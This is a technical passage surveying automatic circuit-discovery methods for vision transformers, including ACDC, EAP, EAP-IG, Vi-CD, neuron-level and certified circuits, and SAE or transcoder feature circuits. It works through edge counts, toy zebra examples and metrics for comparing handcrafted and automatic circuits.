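ACDC's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that it needs a separate run of the model for every edge. The number of edges depends on how finely the researcher divides the inputs of the attention heads. A head reads the residual stream three times, to form the queries and keys that set its attention and the values it copies, and each reading can count as a separate input.

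In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, 13 nodes in each layer add to the residual stream. The attention heads in layer ℓ can therefore read from the embedded image and 13(ℓ − 1) earlier nodes. The MLP in that layer can also read from the layer's own 12 heads, which makes 13ℓ senders, and the logits can read from all 157. If each layer's attention has k separate inputs, the number of edges is

$$k\sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\big(1+13(\ell-1)\big) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}13\,\ell + 157 = 870k + 1{,}014 + 157.$$

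| Receiver | Query, key and value inputs for each head (k = 36) | One input per head (k = 12) | One input per layer (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31,320 | 10,440 | 870 |
| MLPs | 1,014 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Logits | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 | 11,611 | 2,041 |

The total of 32,491 connections matches the figure for GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), and a ViT-B has the same number. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923. The extra 432 are probably links from the three inputs of each of the 144 heads to the head itself.

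ACDC took eight minutes on a data-centre GPU to find a circuit for Wang and colleagues' task, using 50 sentences and one input per head. Larger experiments that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. A ViT-L, with 24 layers of 16 heads, would have 231,877 edges if each head had separate query, key and value inputs.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids running the model once per edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model on the clean input and on the corrupted one, storing what every node adds to the residual stream. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, then gives the gradient at every node, which is how fast the score would change if the node's input changed slightly. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from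 u to v is

$$\big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)\cdot \nabla_v\, m(x),$$

where $r_u(x)$ and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v\, m(x)$ is the gradient of the score m with respect to what v reads on the clean input. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide everything needed to score all the edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, so that edges which lower the score can stay in the circuit.

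The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching in a four-layer language model and found only a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. EAP also tended to estimate an edge's effect at about twice its real size. It still recovered hand-found circuits about as well as ACDC did, perhaps because it only has to identify the important edges, not measure their effects accurately.

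EAP gives an edge a score of zero if the gradient is zero, even when corrupting the edge would change the output. Suppose a stripes signal has a value of 3 on the clean image and 1 on the corrupted one, and that it adds twice its value to the zebra logit but has no further effect above 2. Corrupting the signal lowers the logit by 2, but EAP scores the edge zero because a slight change from 3 doesn't affect the logit. EAP also can't use the KL divergence, because it is at its minimum when nothing has been corrupted, so its gradient is zero everywhere in the model.

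Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It blends the embedded clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients:

$$\big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(\tilde{x} + \tfrac{k}{n}(x-\tilde{x})\right).$$

If the stripes signal rises evenly as the inputs blend, its values at the five steps are 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3. The gradient is 2 at the first two steps and zero at the rest, so it averages 0.8. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives −1.6, which is close to the true effect. In a ViT, the patch embedding is linear, so blending the embeddings of a zebra photograph and its inpainted copy is the same as embedding a photograph with a partly transparent zebra. The model was never trained on such pictures, so its gradients on them may not reflect how it processes ordinary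 ones.

With five steps, EAP-IG is about five times slower than EAP but still much faster than ACDC. On six language tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On the subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP. Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted inputs worked nearly as well as EAP-IG, which did better on only one of the six tasks.

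Neither EAP nor EAP-IG consistently matched real patching. On Wang and colleagues' task, circuits chosen by patching each edge separately reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. On another task, naming the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with the KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit, but real patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have scored well because it omitted heads that work against the right answer.

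### Two redundant edges

The faster methods, EAP and EAP-IG, also score every edge with the rest of the model intact, so they do not measure how the effect of deleting one edge depends on which others have been deleted. ACDC does, but its result therefore depends on the order in which it tests the edges.

Suppose that heads A and B in the toy model both detect the alternation of light and dark, and each sends M1 a signal of 1 for a zebra and 0 for the inpainted image. M1 needs only one of them, so the zebra logit is

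$$2 + 6\,\min(a+b,\,1),$$

where a and b are the two signals. The logit is 8 with both edges, 8 with either one alone and 2 with neither. The algorithm deletes an edge if this lowers the logit by less than 0.5.

If ACDC tests the edge from A first, the logit stays at 8, so ACDC removes the edge. Deleting the edge from B would now lower the logit by 6, so ACDC keeps that edge. If ACDC tests the edge from B first, it keeps the edge from A instead. The table compares this with the other methods.

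| Method | Edges kept | Zebra logit of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, testing A first | B → M1 | 8 |
| ACDC, testing B first | A → M1 | 8 |
| Patching each edge separately | None | 2 |
| EAP | None | 2 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | Both | 8 |

When both signals are 1, their sum is 2 and M1 no longer responds to small changes, so EAP scores both edges at zero. EAP-IG also measures the gradient where the two signals are weak, and estimates an effect of −2.4 for each edge. It does well in this simple example because both signals rise evenly as the images blend.

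Each ACDC circuit has a faithfulness of 1, but removing it from the full model leaves the zebra logit at 8, so the circuit fails the completeness test. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with the same kind of redundancy and found that ACDC kept only one of the two redundant edges.

ACDC's standard order visits later layers first and, within each layer, heads from the highest-numbered to the lowest. If two heads in different layers are redundant, ACDC will therefore delete the later one and keep the earlier one. Someone reading the circuit might conclude that the model does this work early, even though that result comes from the order of the tests. In an experiment on a two-layer language model, visiting each layer's heads in ascending order instead produced better circuits.

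### ACDC for images

Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to ViTs in April 2026 and called the method Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). They took the corrupted values from the inpainted photographs and used only photographs that the model classifies correctly, 128 for each class.

To reduce the number of tests, Żukowska and colleagues give the 12 heads of each layer a single shared input node but keep their outputs separate. This version has 2,041 edges, so one class takes at most 261,248 patched image runs (2,041 × 128), compared with more than four million for the version with 32,491 edges. They say the shared node reduces the number of edges by roughly the number of heads. That is true of the edges into attention, but the total falls only by a factor of 5.7, from 11,611 to 2,041, because the edges into MLPs and logits remain.

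Sharing one input among all the heads in a layer reduces the number of edges but makes the circuit less specific. An edge from M1 to a shared input carries the signal to all 12 heads, so it does not show which heads use the signal, or whether the signal affects where a head attends or what it copies. Sharing inputs also makes percentages of edges hard to compare between studies. A circuit with 10% of the edges in this graph has 204 edges. If each head had its own input, the same circuit could have from 2% of the edges, if none of the 204 enter attention, to 21%, if all of them do.

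The pruning rule is the same as ACDC's and removes an edge if doing so has a small enough effect. An appendix reverses this rule, presumably by mistake, since that would keep the edges that matter least. Żukowska and colleagues measure the effect with the target logit difference, which appears to be the change in the logit of the class under study. They prefer it to the KL divergence because it relates directly to the model's decision. If the algorithm counts only decreases in the logit, it will discard edges that make the class less likely, as ACDC did in GPT-2.

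In the ViT-B trained on ImageNet, the threshold ranges from 0.0164 for miniature poodles to 0.0715 for garbage trucks, and is 0.0551 for zebras. The zebra threshold in CLIP is 0.000457, about 120 times lower, probably because CLIP's logits vary over a much narrower range. The threshold limits the effect of each deletion but not their combined effect. Deleting 90% of the edges at just under 0.0551 each could lower the zebra logit by about 100. Most deletions lower it far less, but the researchers still have to test the finished circuit. They test its accuracy, which is a different measure from the one they used to select the edges.

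### The class-circuit benchmark

The benchmark compares Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random deletion on the same graph, in the ViT-B trained on ImageNet and in a CLIP ViT-B/32. It plots each circuit's accuracy against the percentage of edges kept. On the ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed many more edges for similar accuracy, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. EAP did barely better than random deletion. On CLIP, Vi-CD's circuits again stayed accurate with very few edges, while the other methods' circuits had low accuracy until they were much larger.

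Żukowska and colleagues report that their circuits are up to about ten times sparser than EAP-IG circuits of comparable accuracy. The circuits behind this ratio must be well below the 10% mark, since ten times 10% would be the whole model. They do not explain why EAP performs so badly. It may be that when a model is very confident that an image shows a zebra, small changes in the evidence barely affect its output, so many gradients are close to zero. EAP-IG's better results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

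Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone on a small language model. That would be risky for ViTs if EAP is close to random, because ACDC can't restore an edge that EAP has discarded. EAP-IG might be a safer first step. Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once, and the Vi-CD paper leaves efficient searches in the largest models to future work. Even with shared inputs, a ViT-L has 10,225 edges, five times as many as a ViT-B, and each run takes longer.

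It is unclear how many classes the benchmark covers. The main text refers to every ImageNet class, but the appendices mention the ten classes of a smaller dataset called Imagenette and list thresholds for 20 classes.

Accuracy is also a weak test here, because the researchers measure it only on photographs of the target class. A circuit that produced "zebra" for any picture would score 100%. Another experiment partly answers this concern. The researchers merged the circuits of two Imagenette classes, and the merged circuit could tell photographs of those classes apart without further training.

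Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits on mixed sets of photographs from two classes. Most of the edges they found also appeared in the individual circuits of both classes. They conclude that the model uses the same pathways to recognise a class and to distinguish it from another. The result also suggests that much of a class circuit is not specific to its class and may be needed for almost any photograph. However, the comparison may overstate the overlap, because it counts an edge as part of a class's circuit even if the edge appeared in only one of that class's runs.

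Vi-CD found smaller accurate circuits than the other algorithms in the benchmark. None of the methods involved a handcrafted circuit, so the results do not show whether a person who studied the same model would have chosen the same edges.

### How much the circuits vary

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for a class's circuit on different photographs, the resulting circuits typically had a Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges each would share between 150 and 178 edges at that similarity. Two random sets of that size would share only about 20, for a similarity of 0.05.

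The researchers report that 34.5% of "all edges" appeared in at least 90% of the runs, but they don't say which edges they counted. They probably mean all edges that appeared in at least one run, because a circuit with fewer than 10% of the model's edges could not contain a third of them.

Similar classes have similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis overlaps more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or fish, and the revolver circuit is closest to those for rifles. The same pattern holds for edges that appear in every run. The circuits are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise. However, similar classes also have similar photographs, which could favour the same edges even if some of those edges have little to do with recognising the object.

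Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both models. Most of those leading to other attention layers or to MLPs appeared in fewer than half of the runs. This is a serious limitation because edges from heads make up 1,872 of the 2,041 candidates, or 92%. Only heads move information between patches, so explaining how evidence from the striped flank reaches the CLS token requires knowing which of these edges to trust.

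Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model and suggest that a search produces one of many plausible circuits. Small differences between samples can have this effect when two edges are nearly redundant. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and that, in one sample, deleting the edge from head A lowers the zebra logit by 0.4. The algorithm deletes that edge, and the edge from head B becomes essential. In another sample, the same deletion lowers the logit by 0.6, so the algorithm keeps the edge from head A and can delete the one from head B. The two circuits then differ in both edges, although the model is the same and the measurements differ by only 0.2. The algorithm runs every later test on a different circuit, so the differences can multiply.

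Some of the variation may come from measuring small effects on too few images, since larger samples gave more consistent circuits. Repeating the search on the same images but deleting connections in a different order would help to separate this effect from that of deletion order, because only the order could then cause differences.

Finding a stable edge does not explain what information it carries. An edge from an MLP in layer 5 to the attention in layer 8 carries 768 numbers, and the search shows only that replacing them all together changes the model's answer. Żukowska and colleagues propose examining which neurons carry the most interpretable information along a circuit's edges.

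## Automatic discovery from neurons and learned features

Algorithms that search for individual neurons or learned features instead of whole heads and MLPs can find more specific circuits than Vi-CD does. Most of these algorithms also work without corrupted images, starting from one or a few photographs of a concept.

### Circuits of neurons

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, look for functional connectivity, which is how much the activity of one neuron depends on another's while the network processes a particular set of images. If $a_m$ is the activation of neuron m and $a_n$ is the response of neuron n in the next layer, their algorithm scores the link between them as

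$$S(m,n) = \text{average over images of } |a_m| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m}.$$

A high score means that m is active on these images and that n is sensitive to it.

The user sets k, the number of neurons the circuit has in each layer. The algorithm starts with the k neurons in the first layer that have the highest total scores, then moves forward, choosing the k neurons in each layer with the strongest links to those it has just chosen. It then sweeps back and forth, choosing again until the circuit stops changing. For example, suppose k is 1 and the first layer has a grass neuron and a stripe neuron. The grass neuron scores 5 with a zebra neuron and 4 with a lawn neuron in the next layer, while the stripe neuron scores 7 and 0. The algorithm starts with the grass neuron because its total is higher, then picks the zebra neuron. On the way back, it replaces the grass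 neuron with the stripe neuron, which has a stronger link to the zebra neuron.

Rajaram and colleagues tested the algorithm on a circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1. The circuit consists of a neuron that detects cars and three neurons in the layer before it that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Given 100 photographs of cars and k = 5, the algorithm recovered all four, along with other neurons that respond to cars. It had to return five neurons per layer whether or not they belonged to the circuit, so the extra ones don't show that the hand-found circuit was incomplete. Rajaram and colleagues name this fixed width as the method's main limitation.

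They also built a dataset called CatFish, in which each image shows two ImageNet objects on a plain background and each class is a pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 20 of these classes, then searched for each object's circuit using 25 images. Removing an object's circuit lowered accuracy on the classes that contain the object much more than removing the most active neurons did. Removing the neurons with the largest weights had almost no effect. When they removed the sports car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that includes a loafer, because it had lost only the evidence for the car. They also used the method to find a circuit for written text in CLIP.

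### Several circuits from one photograph

A search over many photographs of zebras returns one circuit for whatever they have in common. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, instead look for several circuits in a single photograph, one for each thing it shows. Their algorithm

1. finds "root" neurons, whose activation on this photograph is in the top 1% for the whole dataset,
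2. sets one root neuron to zero and measures how far each neuron in the next layer falls,
3. keeps the neurons that fall unusually far, provided that they also share enough of their most activating images with the root neuron, and
4. repeats the process from each neuron it has kept, until it finds no more links.

For a photograph of a scoreboard, the algorithm found 17 circuits in a convolutional network, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. Because it works forward from the neurons that respond to the image, it can find concepts that do not affect the final classification.

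In four convolutional networks, removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.4. Kwon and colleagues also applied the method to ViTs, using the neurons in the first layer of each MLP. They chose these partly because earlier work, including *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Yifan Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), indicated that MLP neurons capture many high-level concepts that people can recognise. In a ViT-B/32, the method used a photograph of a cauliflower to find a circuit for round things. Its early neurons respond to balls, flowers and hot air balloons, and its later ones to turtle shells and cherry tomatoes.

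More than 90% of the 33 people in a user study found the links in these circuits appropriate. The third step partly builds in this result, because it only keeps neurons that respond to some of the same images, which favors links that make sense to people. This filter could also discard links that the model uses. If a stripe neuron responds most strongly to deckchairs and a zebra neuron to zebras, they may share too few images for the algorithm to keep the link, even if the zebra neuron depends on the stripe neuron. And since the algorithm silences one neuron at a time, it can miss two neurons that can each compensate for the loss of the other.

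### Circuits that survive a changed dataset

Vi-CD's circuits changed noticeably when Żukowska and colleagues searched with different photographs of the same class, and other methods have the same weakness. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address it with a procedure that works with any discovery algorithm. For each class, they take 50 photographs, delete each one with a probability of 60%, and run the algorithm on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times. A neuron enters the circuit only if they can establish with high confidence that it would appear in more than 95% of such runs.

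The procedure comes with a guarantee, whose reach is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor,$$

where p is the probability of deleting a photograph, τ is the share of runs required, and r is the number of photographs that someone could add, remove or swap without affecting the result. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. The reasoning is fairly simple. If someone swaps one photograph, 60% of the runs delete it anyway and are unaffected. The swap can therefore change at most 40% of the runs, so a neuron that appeared in more than 95% of them still appears in more than 55%. With two swaps, the share could fall as low as 31%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

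Anani and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the circuit stays the same, but they prove a slightly weaker claim, that a neuron in the circuit would still appear in most runs. If someone repeated the whole procedure with the swapped photograph, that neuron could drop from 95% of runs to 60% and no longer qualify for the circuit.

The table shows results for ResNet-101, a convolutional network. The ordinary circuits come from a single run of the same algorithm on all 50 photographs.

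| Test photographs | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual contexts, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits used 34% of the neurons and the ordinary ones 70%. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because, as in the Vi-CD benchmark, each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class. A circuit that is right 94% of the time on photographs where the network is right 7% of the time may be useful, but it does not reproduce what the network does. The ImageNet circuits were also tested on the same photographs used to find them.

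On a ViT-B/16, the accuracy advantage of certified circuits almost disappeared. Their peak accuracy was within about two percentage points of that of ordinary circuits on all five sets of photographs, so the main reason to certify a ViT circuit is stability.

A stable neuron can still be irrelevant to the class. In ResNet-101, certification removed neurons that respond to hands and wrists from the "digital watch" circuit. Hands and wrists appear in only some of the photographs. But if every zebra photograph showed savannah, a savannah neuron would appear in nearly every run and pass easily. A guarantee that covers more changes requires more photographs. With 1,000 per class, Anani and colleagues could cover 59 changes in ResNet-101 and still do better than the ordinary circuits.

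All those runs together take only about 2.4 times as much compute as one, because the algorithm scores each photograph once and reuses the scores. Vi-CD can't reuse scores this way, since each deletion depends on earlier ones. Certifying one of its circuits with the same settings could take around 100 million image runs per class.

Anani and colleagues select neurons in a ViT and include every connection between them. Żukowska and colleagues object that neuron-based methods identify relevant parts without explicitly modelling how those parts connect.

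### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A more basic problem with these circuits is that neurons can be polysemantic, like neuron 2 in the toy zebra model, which responds to both stripes and fences. If a patch contains stripes of strength 3 and a fence of strength 1, the MLP's four neurons have the values (3, 4, 1, 0). It is impossible to tell from neuron 2's value alone how much of the 4 comes from the stripes.

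A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that learns to describe such vectors as sums of a few directions. If it has learned the directions (1, 1, 0, 0) for stripes and (0, 1, 1, 0) for fences, it can describe the patch as 3 of the first plus 1 of the second. A common version, the TopK SAE, computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b,$$

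where x is the original vector, z lists how active each feature is, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to x. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then the direction of one feature.

The SAE learns, without labels, directions that reconstruct the vectors well when only a few are active at a time. These directions often correspond to something people recognise. Researchers still have to choose k and the number of features, and there are no agreed values for ViTs. The reconstruction is imperfect, so part of each vector remains unexplained.

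### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Kim and colleagues, turns these features into circuits. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at each layer of three models: a ViT trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and CLIP. They kept only SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. The features then take the place of the model's own components as nodes, and edges connect features in adjacent layers. To find a circuit for one photograph, the algorithm

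1. computes which features are active at each layer,
2. averages each feature's activation over all tokens,
3. scores the links between features in adjacent layers,
4. keeps the k features in the last layer with the largest effect on the logit of the class, and
5. works backwards, keeping the k features in each layer with the strongest total links to the features it has already kept.

The score of a link from feature u to feature d is

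$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u_0),$$

where m is the class's logit minus the average logit and $u_0$ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose a stripes feature has an activation of 5 and a median of 1. If each unit of stripes adds 0.5 to a zebra feature, and each unit of the zebra feature adds 2 to m, the link scores 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4.

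Like edge attribution patching (EAP), this method estimates effects from gradients, which are noisy in ViTs. Kim and colleagues therefore adapted LibraGrad, which removes some backward gradient paths and rescales others. Gradient noise may also help explain why EAP did barely better than random deletion in the Vi-CD benchmark. Averaging over tokens makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so finding a circuit takes only a few seconds per image.

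The researchers measured faithfulness on 1,500 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Each figure in the table is the area under a curve covering a range of circuit sizes.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, simple method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
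| Features, links to kept features | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The simple method uses ordinary gradients to score each feature by its effect on everything in later layers, including features outside the circuit. Counting only links to features already in the circuit raised faithfulness by 1.5 to 9.3 percentage points, and correcting the gradients added another 20 to 30 points.

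Features scored higher than neurons in all three models. The neurons' low score in the ViT was partly due to bad gradients, since the gradient correction raised it from 26.3% to 61.4%. In CLIP, the correction raised the neurons' score only from 30.2% to 32.4%. That is still 50 points below features, so the choice of unit matters a great deal in CLIP even with the same search procedure.

The 94.1% faithfulness is an average over circuit sizes. The table does not separately report faithfulness for the circuits small enough for people to read, which have three features per layer.

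### What the averages hide

Averaging over tokens discards where things are in the image. Kim and colleagues justify this by arguing that many tokens encode similar features, which is reasonable for a photograph of a single apple. Averaging would not work for the task Lepori and colleagues studied, in which a ViT judges whether two objects are the same. An image with a red circle and a blue square has the same average amounts of red, blue, circle and square as an image with a blue circle and a red square. To explain how the model compares the objects, a circuit would have to record which colour belongs to which shape.

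The circuits also leave out the attention heads and MLPs. A link from stripes in layer 5 to zebra in layer 6 could come from a head that collected stripes from several patches or from an MLP that combined stripes with a mane on the same patch, and the link's score would be the same in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that their method captures these parts only indirectly and does not explain what they do. Vi-CD's circuits have the opposite limitation, because they specify which component sends a signal but not what the signal represents.

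Some links between features may not involve any computation. The residual stream carries information forward unless something cancels it, so a feature for green in layer 3 can reappear in layer 4 because nothing has changed it. Kim and colleagues found that many strongly linked features point in nearly the same direction, and they take this as evidence that the links reflect information preserved in the stream. If this plausible interpretation is right, a circuit with features in 11 layers may contain far fewer than 11 computational steps.

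Each circuit explains how the model processes one photograph. When the researchers compared circuits of 100 features per layer, those for photographs of the same class became more alike in later layers, while those for different classes stayed dissimilar. The circuit for one zebra photograph is therefore a better guide to how the model processes other zebra photographs in its later layers than in its earlier ones.

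### Putting names to 6,600 features

The algorithm returns feature numbers, and people have to work out what each feature means. Kim and colleagues labelled 200 features in each layer they studied, about 6,600 across the three models. For each feature, they looked at the images that activated it most, the patches where it was active and the classes it responded to most, then checked one another's labels. Patches were especially important in the early layers, where features that seem meaningless from whole images respond consistently to small patterns. One detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies within a single patch.

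To check that features are easier to interpret than neurons, the researchers rated a random mixture of both without knowing which was which. They also asked 16 people from outside the field to do the same. Both groups rated features as easier to interpret in every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the gap between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene.

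The labels let readers interpret a circuit as an explanation. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit contains features for green in layers 0 to 5, round shapes in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9. This progression is close to what a person might have guessed, so it is easy to believe, but it is also easy to read into a list of loosely related features.

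A better test of the labels is whether they predict the effect of an intervention. Kim and colleagues took seven ImageNet classes known to depend on misleading cues, such as freight cars, which often have graffiti on them. For each class, they examined the circuit for one photograph, identified the feature for the misleading cue, and removed it from the model. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The model also got better at telling photographs of the object from photographs that contained only the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, close to the 0.917 achieved by a method that analyses every training image in the class. The graffiti label was therefore accurate enough to guide a successful repair. But the researchers already knew that these classes had misleading cues, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would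 notice an unknown one.

### Curves and positions

While labelling features, the researchers came across curve detectors in the ViT. They tested them as Cammarata's group had tested the curve neurons in InceptionV1, by rotating a curve through every angle and recording the response. Each feature in the second layer responded to a particular orientation, and together they covered the full circle.

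Kim and colleagues then used the same method to trace a circuit for a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve, replacing the class's logit with the feature's activation. Features for colour contrast in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2. The layer 3 feature combines curves and lines. InceptionV1 also builds curves from lines and lines from contrast, so two very different architectures seem to have learned a similar sequence. The similarity may be limited to that sequence. In InceptionV1, the kernels show how short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. The ViT circuit has no equivalent, because the method averages over patches and leaves out the heads that would have to join pieces from different patches.

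The ViT also has position detectors, which have no counterpart in the InceptionV1 curve articles. Averaging each feature's activation at every patch over many images revealed them automatically. In early layers, some respond to a single row, column or patch whatever the image shows. Detectors in later layers cover broader, less distinct areas, probably because attention has mixed information from different places. Together, the detectors cover the entire image.

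To see what the model uses these detectors for, Kim and colleagues traced the circuit of a layer 3 feature that responds to the left side of objects. Two narrow position detectors in layer 0 feed a broader one in layer 1, which contributes to the layer 3 feature. They conclude that position detectors give other features the spatial information required to determine how objects are arranged.

Position detectors alone can't explain a feature that finds the left side of an object, because that side may be anywhere in the picture. The feature must also depend on where the object is, and that information has to come from the circuit's other nodes. One of them is the layer 2 error term, the part of the residual stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which no one can label. The circuit therefore shows that position detectors contribute to the feature, but not how the model combines them with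 the object's outline.

### Labelling without people

Annotating thousands of features by hand is slow and subjective, and two studies from 2026 automate most of the work. *Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViSAE, a set of tools for finding and labelling circuits of SAE features in ViTs. It includes 64,000 test images and a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts, which software can use to name features. The researchers report that the images cover concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet and that interpretations are 28.7% more accurate with this vocabulary than with existing ones. A fixed vocabulary makes labels easier to compare but limits them to the concepts it includes.

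ViSAE also lets a user edit the concepts inside a model. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds, editing improved accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 48.2%. This is good evidence that the edited concepts affect the model's answers, but weaker evidence that the circuits are correct, because removing a background feature can help even if the algorithm has traced the wrong links to it.

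Ding and colleagues replaced SAEs, which reconstruct a vector from itself, with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features. A circuit of these features therefore approximates what the MLPs compute, which the residual replacement model leaves out. The heads still do not appear as nodes, and the method still averages over patches. Each transcoder also keeps 1,024 features active at once, more than the 768 numbers in a ViT-B token, so it is sparse only relative to its full set of features.

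The dataset contains about 270,000 icons for 1,355 abstract concepts, such as "angry". For each icon, the algorithm starts at the concept's logit and traces every positive contribution back towards the input. It measures each feature's importance by dividing credit among the links in proportion to their contributions. If the "angry" logit receives 3 from a feature for an upset face and 1 from a feature for fire, the face gets 0.75 of the credit and the fire gets 0.25. If a feature for red provides all of the input to fire and a third of the input to the face, it gets all of the fire's 0.25 and a third of the face's 0.75, for a total of 0.5. Features that count against a concept get no credit, so the circuits can't show how the model rules out "embarrassed".

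The early layers of the resulting circuits mostly represent colours and simple shapes. Later layers represent objects such as fire and faces, and then the abstract concept. For icons that contain written words, the circuits instead progress from shapes to text. The researchers also intervened on the intermediate features and report that the model depends on them to recognise abstract concepts.

To label a feature, the software measures which of the concrete concepts found by a language model tend to be present when the feature is active. It then discards any label for something that is not in the current icon. People who checked the annotations found that, on average, only 0.68 of the ten concepts listed for an icon were missing from it, compared with 8.36 for random lists. The annotations are fairly reliable, but discarding labels can make features look simpler than they are. A feature that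 responds to both red things and circles is labeled "red" on a red square and "circle" on a blue circle, so each circuit is easy to read even though the feature is polysemantic. The labels also can't show when a feature responds to one thing as if it were another. If a fire feature responds to an orange leaf, the software can't label it "fire", because the icon contains no fire.

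## Measuring how far a handcrafted and an automatic circuit agree

Suppose a researcher works out by hand that a ViT recognises zebras through a circuit of 20 edges. An algorithm selects 30 edges for the same behaviour, and 15 of them are also in the researcher's circuit. Recall is the share of the handcrafted circuit that the algorithm found, which is 15/20, or 75%. Precision is the share of the algorithm's circuit that the researcher also chose, which is 15/30, or 50%. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared edges divided by the number of different edges across both circuits, which is 15/35, or 0.43.

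Jaccard similarity depends heavily on the sizes of the circuits. If the algorithm had returned 200 edges, including all 20 of the researcher's, recall would be 100% but the similarity would be only 0.10, the highest value possible for circuits of those sizes.

Some edges will match by luck. If the graph has N edges and the circuits have K and n of them, the probability that a random choice produces exactly k matches is

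$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Hanna and colleagues use this formula to test whether an overlap is larger than chance. In the 2,041-edge graph that Żukowska and colleagues used for ViTs, random circuits of 20 and 30 edges would share 0.3 edges on average, so chance can't explain 15 matches. But circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap more than chance predicts, because some components help with almost any input. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine language tasks and found a Jaccard similarity of at least about 0.25 between the nodes of every pair, although most circuits for unrelated tasks were useless on each other's task. A more demanding control for the zebra circuit would be the algorithm's circuit for garbage trucks. If that circuit also contained 14 of the researcher's 20 edges, the 15 matches would be weak evidence that the two methods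 agree on edges specific to zebras.

Most algorithms have a threshold that controls the size of the circuit they return, so researchers often plot recall against the false positive rate across thresholds and report the area under this curve (AUC). The false positive rate is the share of edges outside the handcrafted circuit that the algorithm selects. A perfect AUC is 1, and guessing would give 0.5. When circuits are small, AUC can make the agreement look better than it is. In the example, the false positive rate is only 15/2,021, or 0.7%, although half of the algorithm's edges are not on the researcher's list. At a false positive rate of 5%, which still looks low, the algorithm would return 101 wrong edges along with the 15 right ones.

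### Putting both circuits in the same units

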